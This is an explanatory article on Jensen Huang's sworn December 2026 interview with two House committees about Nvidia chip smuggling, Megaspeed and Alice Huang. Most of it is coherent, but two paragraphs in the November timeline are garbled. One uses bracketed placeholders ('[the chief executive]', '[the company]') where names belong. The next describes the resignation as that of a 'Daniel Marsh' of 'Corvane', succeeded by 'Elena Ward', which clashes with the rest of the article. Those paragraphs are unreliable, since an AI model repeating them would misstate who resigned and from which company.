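# Jensen Huang's sworn testimony to two House committees, December 2026

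## Why Congress called Nvidia's chief executive

On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, answered questions under oath from the leaders of two US House of Representatives committees, the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The latter, usually called the Select Committee on China, investigates and recommends policy. They questioned him in a transcribed interview, in which a committee questions a witness in private and a reporter records every word. They asked him about the smuggling of AI chips to China, his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, and his dealings with the Trump administration.

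Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud-computing firm that bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale, links the first two subjects. The businesswoman, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), used to run it. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing denies that Alice Huang was a spy. Lawmakers had been asking about Nvidia's sales in Asia for a year and a half before the affair became public, and it gave them a reason to question Jensen Huang himself.

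### The chips and the controls on them

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It has also invested in companies that buy those chips (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and still owns about 3.61% of it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion in early November 2026.

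Since 2022 the US government has sharply limited which AI chips companies may export to China. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) describes the aim as limiting Beijing's access to computing technology with possible military uses. After the restrictions began, Nvidia offered China less powerful chips that complied with them, and Huang has argued for years that American companies should be free to compete there. On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump moved partway towards that view by announcing that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The more advanced Blackwell generation remained barred. Rep. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, objected at once. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he warned of giving China "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its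 domestic capabilities" (Moolenaar, 2025).

According to Fortune (2025), the export controls bar anyone from selling Nvidia's advanced AI chips to Chinese end users without a licence. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the licensing system, and declares the goods, their end user and their intended use. The bureau can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

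The export controls are weakest after the first sale. A buyer in a third country can illegally pass controlled chips on to someone in China, which is called chip diversion or smuggling. It can also keep the chips in its own data centre and rent out their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Renting was a legal grey area for years, as The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described it in October 2025, and the US government tightened the rules on it in mid-November 2026. Experts told the newspaper that smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of blocked chips into China.

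Whether the original seller is to blame for a diversion depends largely on what it knew. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking minority member of the Senate Banking Committee, explained the rule in a letter to Nvidia on June 1, 2026. A company can break the law by exporting without a licence or by "causing, aiding, or abetting" someone else's violation. Commerce Department guidance tells sellers to investigate "red flags", which are unusual circumstances suggesting that goods are going somewhere they should not. If a seller ships despite a red flag it cannot explain, regulators may treat it as having known about the diversion. Deliberately ignoring red flags can also count against the seller when regulators set the penalty.

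This standard is one reason Huang's private life mattered to export-control investigators. If Huang was close to the head of a suspect customer, anything she told him or he might have been expected to ask her bears on what Nvidia knew.

Warren also objected to Huang's repeated statements in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Bloomberg carried one such statement on November 20, the day the Justice Department announced arrests over the export of Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two larger cases followed. One involved $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In the other, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers. Indictments are allegations, but by the spring of 2026 it had become hard to maintain that no evidence existed. Warren later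 invited Huang to a public hearing on June 11, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026).

The House had started earlier. The Select Committee on China opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales to China and Southeast Asia in April 2025.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, as it expanded into cloud computing for AI. By that November it was an official Nvidia cloud partner for the Asia Pacific region, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced its corporate records further back and found a network of companies connecting it to past Chinese state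 investment.

Megaspeed grew very quickly. The New York Times put its spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion, a figure repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg later concluded that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg also found that the company had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. This suggests that some of the hardware is elsewhere, but doesn't show that any of it is in China.

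Governments began investigating before the press did. US authorities opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and other firms over possible false declarations in server purchases. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US Justice and Commerce departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. Yet when the New York Times published its findings in October 2025, Nvidia publicly disputed that Megaspeed had ties to China.

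The American inquiry is now a criminal investigation under the Justice Department. Singapore's inquiry is also still open and covers Megaspeed and six people linked to it. In November 2026 Singapore said it had received only "limited" help from the US, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to anyone on the list. The department cited a "significant risk" that the listed firms were involved in diversion or would become involved. That is a much lower standard than proof, and no authority has so far found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

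At the same time, the department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Megaspeed customer and Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments were common in the industry. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted a restricted chip and that it will fight the listing. If this account of the deal is right, the payments were for renting capacity, which is a grey area, and are not evidence that chips crossed a border.

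Megaspeed says its business is lawful. In its first statement after the scandal broke, the company said it took US export law "extremely seriously", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company had also hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors. A credible count could resolve much of the dispute, which is mainly about where the chips are.

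### Alice Huang

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen with good connections at the top of the AI chip industry, according to press reports collected in *Who is Alice Huang?* (Cole, 2026). She controlled Megaspeed until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore-registered company, but stayed on as chief executive and chairperson. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

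The first known photograph of her with Jensen Huang dates from June 7, 2024, at Computex, a technology fair in Taipei. On May 22, 2025, a Taiwanese broadcaster filmed them leaving a restaurant in the same city after a dinner he hosted. The inspection of Megaspeed's premises took place the following month. The New York Times mentioned in October 2025 that the two had been socialising, and Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) identifies that article as the first public link between them. The Times article attracted little notice outside the trade debate over chips.

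A much graver allegation came a year later, in late October 2026. The same newspaper reported that, according to US intelligence, China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. The ministry reportedly wanted information about American AI chips, and perhaps also a way to influence Nvidia to press for wider Chinese access to them. A follow-up, The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), reported that she was in touch with an officer of the ministry from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. That period overlaps with at least part of the affair and with part of the time in which Megaspeed was buying chips. The newspaper's sources also said that her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the ministry. Neither she nor Kang responded to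 the newspaper's requests for comment.

ABC News' *Woman at center of Nvidia scandal* (2026) confirmed through the network's own sources that she had been in contact with a ministry official, but the nature of that contact is less clear. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reported that US officials told congressional staff the ministry may instead have been watching her and sought information from her after the affair had begun. In that case, the ministry would have approached her because of whom she already knew. The published dates are consistent with this, since the earliest reported contact came almost a year after the Computex photograph, but US officials are still trying to establish how far back her links with the ministry go.

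The US government has not taken a single public position either. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy. Singapore investigated her over the server declarations and says it did not investigate her for espionage. Beijing called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Huang denies that he gave away secrets and says he did not believe she was a spy, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026). He gave the committees a fuller account under oath. Mollman found no public evidence that Huang knowingly acted for China or knew of any intelligence role on her part.

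The administration had known of the suspicion for about a year. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) dates Trump's first briefing to the fall of 2025 and his second to May 12, 2026, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised the matter aboard Air Force One. Between the two briefings, Trump appointed Huang to his council of science and technology advisers. Officials told the New York Times that the president played down the concern both times. Nobody in the administration gave Huang a "defensive briefing", the usual warning to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. So when the story broke, members of Congress had questions for the executive branch as well as for Nvidia.

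### From the first letter to December 1

The New York Times published the espionage allegation on October 29, 2026. (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) gives October 30, the date in Singapore.) On November 5, three Republican committee chairmen wrote to Huang: Moolenaar, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and Rick Crawford of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), they wanted a joint, closed-door briefing on November 18 and gave him until November 11 to accept or offer another date. They raised concerns about his interactions with Alice Huang and about Nvidia's defences against espionage by foreign adversaries.

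On November 8 [the chief executive] wrote to [the company]'s employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He named nobody. [A newspaper] reported the same day that he had acknowledged to the board a relationship with the executive whom US intelligence had linked to the Chinese ministry. He had first described his contacts with her as normal dealings with a business customer, and that change of account was bound to affect how lawmakers weighed his later answers. The board opened an independent investigation, but before it was finished the board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

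The chairmen still had no answer on Tuesday, November 10, when Mast said he was prepared to subpoena Huang if none came by Wednesday, ABC News reported in *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Unlike a letter, which Huang was free to decline, a subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents.

On Wednesday, the Harbor Ledger reported that Daniel Marsh had also had an affair with a Corvane executive who reported to him. The board met that day, and on Thursday, November 12, Marsh resigned as chief executive and left the board. Elena Ward, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Corvane's shares fell by more than 12% in early trading, a loss of about $500 billion in market value.

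The evening Huang resigned, the chairmen sent a second round of letters, this time to three people: Huang, as the former chief executive; Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel (its chief lawyer); and Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce whose responsibilities include export controls. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) describes all three letters as requests to appear before Congress. The first letter had been mainly about Huang and his contacts. By writing to Teter and Kessler, the chairmen extended the inquiry to the company that sold the chips and the office that enforces the rules on those sales. They also called on Congress to attach four export-control bills to the annual defense authorization bill.

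Negotiations followed, and by November 17 Huang had agreed to testify behind closed doors on December 1, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. The threat of a subpoena had been enough to secure his agreement. He would testify under oath and with a transcript, although the chairmen had first requested only a briefing.

When he agreed to this, Huang had no job at Nvidia and little prospect of returning. He posted that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked him, but the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him. Supporters including Elon Musk signed a petition on his behalf. The decisive push came from the White House over the weekend of November 21 and 22. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen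 Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Vance spoke privately with Huang, and the committees later asked about that conversation. Vance also helped secure two assurances that the board needed, that the administration did not regard Huang as a threat to national security and that Huang was not facing criminal charges. On Sunday Trump wrote publicly that reinstatement would be best for the company and the country.

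Nvidia's board voted unanimously on Monday, November 23, to bring Huang back (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He had left eleven days earlier, on November 12 (Business Standard, 2026, *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*). The shares opened 33% higher. "I believe my intervention was very important," Trump told CNBC.

By Trump's account, Blanche had confirmed only that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang himself. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was unaffected, and the Commerce Department blacklisted the company the day Huang was reinstated. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors was still examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was reportedly looking into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.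 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act". The reinstatement also raised the stakes of an interview the House committees had already scheduled. They had arranged to question a former executive, but would now be questioning the serving head of Nvidia, for whom the administration had just vouched.

The House Intelligence Committee did not take part in the interview, although its chairman, Crawford, had signed the letters with the other two chairmen. His reason for signing is fairly clear, since his committee oversees the US spy agencies and the chairmen had written on November 5 that Chinese infiltration was "core to the investigative work of our three committees". Huamani and Madhani still expected all three committees to take part when they wrote on November 23, but *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress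 he didn't compromise national security* (Javaid and Bond, 2026) names only Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China as the interviewers. Why the Intelligence Committee dropped out is unclear. It may have preferred to question the agencies directly about their classified reports, which it could hardly discuss with Huang in front of a reporter and two other committees' staff, but that is a guess.

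## How the sworn interview was conducted

Each committee's chairman and ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, questioned Huang on December 1. For Foreign Affairs, they were Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, and Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat. For the Select Committee on China, they were John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. Huang had his own lawyer, Joshua Levy, with him.

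In House practice the two parties usually take turns of up to an hour each, with the majority going first. The page references in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) show the rough order of the questions. The questioners had reached the evidence of chip smuggling by page 14 of the transcript and Megaspeed by page 16. Huang's security clearance comes up on page 30, his relationship with Alice Huang on page 32, and his habit of deleting messages on page 73. The questions return to Alice Huang on page 148, this time about her husband, and deal with Blackwell chips and China after page 200. Some repetition of subjects would be expected when several questioners each bring their own list.

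The leading lawmakers asked questions themselves, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026), although committee staff do much of the questioning in most interviews of this kind. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) quotes a questioner, not identified in the transcript, who asked Huang whether he had "a memory disorder". This may have been an aide, because committees often black out staff names before they publish a transcript.

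Levy's role depended on ground rules that staff normally read out at the start. These usually let a witness consult his lawyer whenever he likes. The lawyer can object to a question or advise him not to answer it, but cannot testify in his place. When the two want to talk privately, the reporter stops typing and the questioners' clock stops.

Those pauses probably explain why news outlets disagree about how long the interview lasted. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang transcript shows 'a willful blindness', House chairs say* that Huang answered under oath for nearly 11 hours. Tangermann (2026) gave 11 hours in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, other reports gave more than 11, and NPR said nearly 12. The longer figure fits the time Huang spent on Capitol Hill. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang tells US lawmakers he didn't share sensitive information*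 that he arrived at 9:42 a.m. Washington time, and the Associated Press published *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) at 9:53 that evening. The shorter figures probably leave out some or all of the breaks. The transcript also points to long breaks, because it runs to 253 pages, or about 23 for each of 11 hours, and continuous talk would normally fill a good many more.

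### The opening statement

Huang's opening statement was public before the closed session began (Georgia Asian Times, *Nvidia CEO says he never gave secrets to suspected Chinese spy*, 2026). For most of the day, people outside the room could read no other part of his testimony.

According to Reuters' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026), Huang said he did not believe that he had given Alice Huang "sensitive or confidential information" or that she was a spy. He said that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*, quotes his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law. Huang also told the committees that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*).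 He thereby accepted the principle behind export controls without committing himself to any particular rule.

Each of these denials is about what Huang believed or knew. He said he knew of no chip that had reached China through Megaspeed, which is a narrower claim than saying none had. Any careful lawyer would recommend such wording, and an honest witness with incomplete knowledge would use it too. It also makes the statement much harder to prove false, because a prosecutor would have to show what Huang knew or believed as well as where the chips went.

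### Interviews, depositions and hearings

Congress has several ways of taking evidence from a witness, and they differ in how much pressure they put on him.

| | Transcribed interview | Deposition | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Voluntary | On the chairman's order, usually with a subpoena | By invitation or subpoena |
| Oath | Usually none, but Huang took one | Always | If the committee chooses |
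| Questioners | Mostly staff, though members led here | Mostly staff | Members, usually for about five minutes each |
| Publicity | Private, with a transcript the committee may publish | Private, with a transcript the committee may publish | Open, and usually streamed live |

Huang was interviewed under oath, as in a deposition, but he took part voluntarily. He could in principle have refused a question or walked out, and the chairmen would then have needed a subpoena to compel his testimony. Unlike declining an invitation, defying a subpoena can lead to a charge of contempt of Congress.

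An invitation to testify does not bind a witness, as Huang had already shown. The June invitation from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) allotted him five minutes of oral testimony before the senators' questions. He declined it and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

A deposition would also have limited what Levy could do. Under House regulations, a lawyer at a deposition must keep objections short and not argue or suggest an answer. The witness may refuse to answer a question only to preserve a legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of talks with his lawyer, and the chairman can overrule him. No House rule sets similar limits for a transcribed interview, where the two sides agree on the terms.

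The closed format gave the committees more time for questions. At a public hearing, a senator with five minutes can ask perhaps half a dozen questions, and a witness who answers slowly can use up the turn. On December 1, a questioner could raise the same point repeatedly. The Foreign Affairs Committee's reference for a single issue, whether there was evidence of chip smuggling, covers most of two pages and describes "repeated follow-ups". The drawback was that the public could not watch. Huang testified publicly two days later, as recorded in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

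The committees held a closed interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2, the day after Huang's. It lasted nine hours, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). Questioning the two men separately and on consecutive days let the committees compare their accounts before either transcript was public.

### The legal risk of a false answer

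Three federal crimes are relevant to lying in an interview like this one. Each normally carries up to five years in prison.

The broadest relevant law is the false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001. It covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. A false statement is material if it could have influenced the inquiry. For Congress, the law applies to investigations conducted under a committee's authority and in line with House or Senate rules. It does not require an oath. Jackson (2026) noted in *My Questions for Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, a lawyer's newsletter published on the morning of the interview, that Huang faced this legal risk whether or not he was sworn.

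The oath matters because a person commits perjury under 18 U.S.C. 1621 by wilfully stating something material that he does not believe to be true, under an oath authorised by federal law and taken before "a competent tribunal, officer, or person". Whether that covers a transcribed interview is open to argument. Prosecutors could cite a federal statute that allows committee chairmen, and members of Congress generally, to swear in witnesses in matters before a committee. The defence could cite *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), in which the Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction because the jury had not had to find that a quorum of the House committee was present when the witness testified. House committees may now set a quorum for taking testimony as low as two members. Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on China each had two members taking part on December 1, so each could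 have met that minimum while both its members were in the room. A defence lawyer could still argue that an informal interview is not a sitting of the committee.

Prosecutors would have little reason to fight over this, because the false-statements law carries the same maximum sentence as perjury and does not require an oath. It also avoids an old rule in perjury cases that one witness's uncorroborated word is not enough to prove a statement false. Prosecutors used the false-statements and obstruction laws, rather than the perjury law, to charge Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Trump, over his 2017 closed-door testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. A jury convicted him in 2019, and Trump pardoned him the following year.

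Obstruction of a congressional inquiry under 18 U.S.C. 1505 requires a corrupt attempt to impede the investigation. Congress has defined "corruptly" to include making a "false or misleading statement" for an improper purpose, as well as withholding or destroying documents. The word "misleading" matters because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads.

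Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva, and his answer implied that he had not. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead, because the questioner should notice an evasive answer and ask again. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to the false-statements law. Prosecutors have more room to punish a misleading answer with an obstruction charge, but they must then prove the corrupt purpose.

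*Bronston* gives a questioner good reason to ask precise questions, because a vague question followed by a carefully worded answer leaves a prosecutor with very little to work with. If Huang says he knows of no diversion by Megaspeed, the useful next questions are whether anyone ever told him of a suspicion, who did and when.

"I do not recall" is a claim about the witness's own memory, so it is false if he does remember. A witness who says it dishonestly about something material can face prosecution under any of the three laws. This is hard to prove because nobody can inspect a memory directly. Prosecutors instead consider how recent and important the event was, how often the witness discussed it, and whether messages or other people's testimony show that he had it in mind at the time. They used this kind of evidence against Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff.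 Libby told investigators that he had forgotten learning a CIA officer's identity from Cheney and had later heard it from a journalist as if for the first time. Several witnesses described conversations Libby had about her in the weeks between, and in 2007 a jury convicted him of perjury, obstruction and making false statements.

By that standard, the number of times Huang said he did not know or recall does not prove a crime. An executive can honestly forget a great deal, particularly about a company as large as Nvidia. A prosecutor would look for a specific answer about a specific event, and then for a document or witness showing that Huang remembered it. Teter's interview could matter here. According to Paoletto, Mast said afterwards that it "absolutely" contradicted Huang's, but a conflict between two witnesses does not establish which is wrong or whether that witness lied.

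The first public call for a prosecution concerned the Senate hearing, after which Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would start asking her committee colleagues about a referral to the Justice Department, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). Legal experts cited in Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout* (2026) thought an indictment was unlikely. The House interview would still matter in such a case because it gives investigators an earlier sworn account to compare with the Senate one.

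### The release of the transcript

The interview was private, but members who attended described it to reporters the same evening, and by the next day the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published a document headed "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists". Partial accounts like these were easy to misread. Tangermann's article stated that Huang had admitted that Nvidia itself smuggled chips into China, but in the answer it cites, Huang said only that he had seen reports that smuggling had occurred, and he did not deny it.

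The two committees released the transcript within about ten minutes of each other on the evening of Friday, December 4. Both called it "complete", although the published version has redactions. The chairmen issued a joint statement accusing Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security, but each committee chose its own excerpts. Foreign Affairs listed thirteen highlights, nearly all with page and line numbers, mostly about his memory, Megaspeed, Alice Huang and the security of his devices. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reproduced passages under six headings, with more on what he knew about Chinese espionage and on the ethics of selling chips. Some of the headings are argumentative, such as the committee's judgement that an answer about lawful sales "shows no concern for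 human rights".

Republicans control both committees, and neither selection mentions Huang's dealings with the Trump administration. NPR's account of the same transcript opens with those dealings. Meeks questioned Huang about Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, and Khanna asked about the president's part in his return as chief executive. The Foreign Affairs Committee highlighted that Huang routinely deletes his messages. It left out an exchange that NPR also reported, in which the committee asked whether he deleted his messages with the president and he said he could not recall.

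## His answers on Megaspeed and smuggled chips

The questions about smuggling came early, from page 14, line 19 to page 16, line 13 of the 253-page transcript, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's list of excerpts. The passage on Megaspeed starts four lines later and ends at the top of page 19. Together they fill little more than four pages.

### Whether anyone had smuggled chips

The committees began with a claim Huang made in May 2025, when he was not under oath. He told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that smuggling was implausible because a complete Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, says Huang made a similar denial to Congress in March 2025. Earlier that month, Singapore had arrested several people on suspicion of smuggling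 Nvidia chips.

Questioners asked Huang "numerous times" whether he stood by his earlier remarks, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He would not say, and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" export compliance procedures. Eventually he said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it. He called smuggling a "complex problem".

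Either direct answer would have hurt him. Saying yes would have turned a casual remark into sworn testimony after prosecutors had already brought several smuggling cases, and saying no would have conceded that he had misinformed the public and investors.

Members of both parties described his answer as a reversal. Mast told reporters that Huang had "recanted" his view that there had been little or no smuggling, as Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness*. Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". The answer in the committee's own summary is weaker, because Huang's declining to deny a report does not show that he believed it. He went further at the Senate hearing two days later, telling the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and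 Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He did not say in either session that Nvidia or Megaspeed had done the smuggling.

His new position makes his 2025 wording hard to defend, though it does not prove that he was lying then. Nvidia could have said that its own checks had found no diversion. Huang instead said there was no evidence of diversion, when the police in Singapore evidently thought they had some.

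### What he could say about Megaspeed

Huang put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm that Alice Huang used to run, at "a few billion dollars", according to Stanciuc. The Foreign Affairs Committee's summary says he did not know or recall the revenue from Megaspeed or the number of chips. The two accounts are compatible if he gave a rough estimate but no exact figure. His estimate fits the New York Times' figure of about $2 billion.

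Huang did not know or recall whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries, though the Commerce Department had blacklisted the company and six affiliates eight days earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. He also could not describe what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang before selling to the company. He said only that he used to think it had "good operations". Mast said Huang had given similar answers about Megaspeed's business model.

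Some of this ignorance is believable. Nvidia sells well over $100 billion of products a year, and the chief executive of a company that size would not normally read a customer's corporate filings. But by December 2026 Megaspeed was under criminal investigation and was the main reason for the interview, and Huang had known for weeks that he would be asked about it.

He was somewhat more definite about inspections. According to NPR, he said Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. He also said he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. He later said he had discussed Megaspeed with Tim Teter, the general counsel, but did not recall the details (transcript, pages 42 and 43).

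At the Senate hearing he did give a reason, reported in IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). He said Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, where some equipment was still in boxes. Teter learned that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them look inside some of the boxes, and halted shipments. Huang said he heard about the decision later and could not recall when. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators had asked for records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month. Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the department about its decision, but Huang did not know.

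Huang may have asked his staff about the matter between the two sessions, which would be sensible preparation for a public hearing and would make both answers honest. If he already knew about the boxes on December 1, his House answer was false. No public evidence settles whether he knew by then, but a record of when Teter told him would.

The boxes also weaken what he said about the site visits. Nvidia's staff could not say what was in boxes they were not allowed to open, so the finding of "no evidence" covers only the equipment they could see. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that raises further doubts. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should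 be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

It is also unclear how well the sales ban worked. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department has allowed. Yet Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, into Malaysia that November, according to trade records cited by Bloomberg. They were worth about $787 million. Deutscher cites a New York Times report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after blocking it. The two figures are close, so they may describe largely the same chips. Import records don't necessarily show who sold the chips, and a server maker could have supplied ones it had bought from Nvidia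 earlier. A delivery to Malaysia also doesn't show that any chips went on to China.

In late November 2026, days before the interview, another Bloomberg report linked Megaspeed to a data centre campus in China that, according to regulatory filings, houses smuggled Nvidia processors. A company controlled by Alice Huang reportedly owns at least some of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his opening statement to the House, Jensen Huang nevertheless said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." His written testimony to the Senate said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The House version is about what Megaspeed did, as far as he knew on December 1, while the Senate version is about what he used to believe. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but the Senate wording is safer for him because it would remain true even if investigators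 proved the diversion.

### How chips leak

Huang's general explanation was that Nvidia makes a component and other companies decide where it ends up. The chips go into computers, which go to data centres or cloud-computing services. He told the House that there are "too many points of leakages" along the way. He gave the senators much the same explanation.

Nvidia sells many of its processors to manufacturers that build them into servers. It knows which manufacturers it supplied and how many chips it shipped, but it relies on them to report who bought the servers. Those reports can be badly wrong. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that had reached Megaspeed through such manufacturers, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low.

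A finished server is much easier to divert than Huang's remark about two tons suggests. Many AI servers hold eight processors and fit on a pallet. A distributor can sell one to a shell company, which can ship it to another country under a false description. The $510 million Supermicro case concerns servers rather than loose chips. Once a server has changed hands two or three times, Nvidia may have no contract with the holder and no right to ask where it is.

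Once the server reaches a data centre, Nvidia can ask to see it, as it did in Malaysia. But the owner can refuse to open the boxes, and a visit shows only where the equipment is on that day. The owner can move it afterwards. Software that reports a chip's location could partly address this problem, and Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had begun using technology to help detect smuggling.

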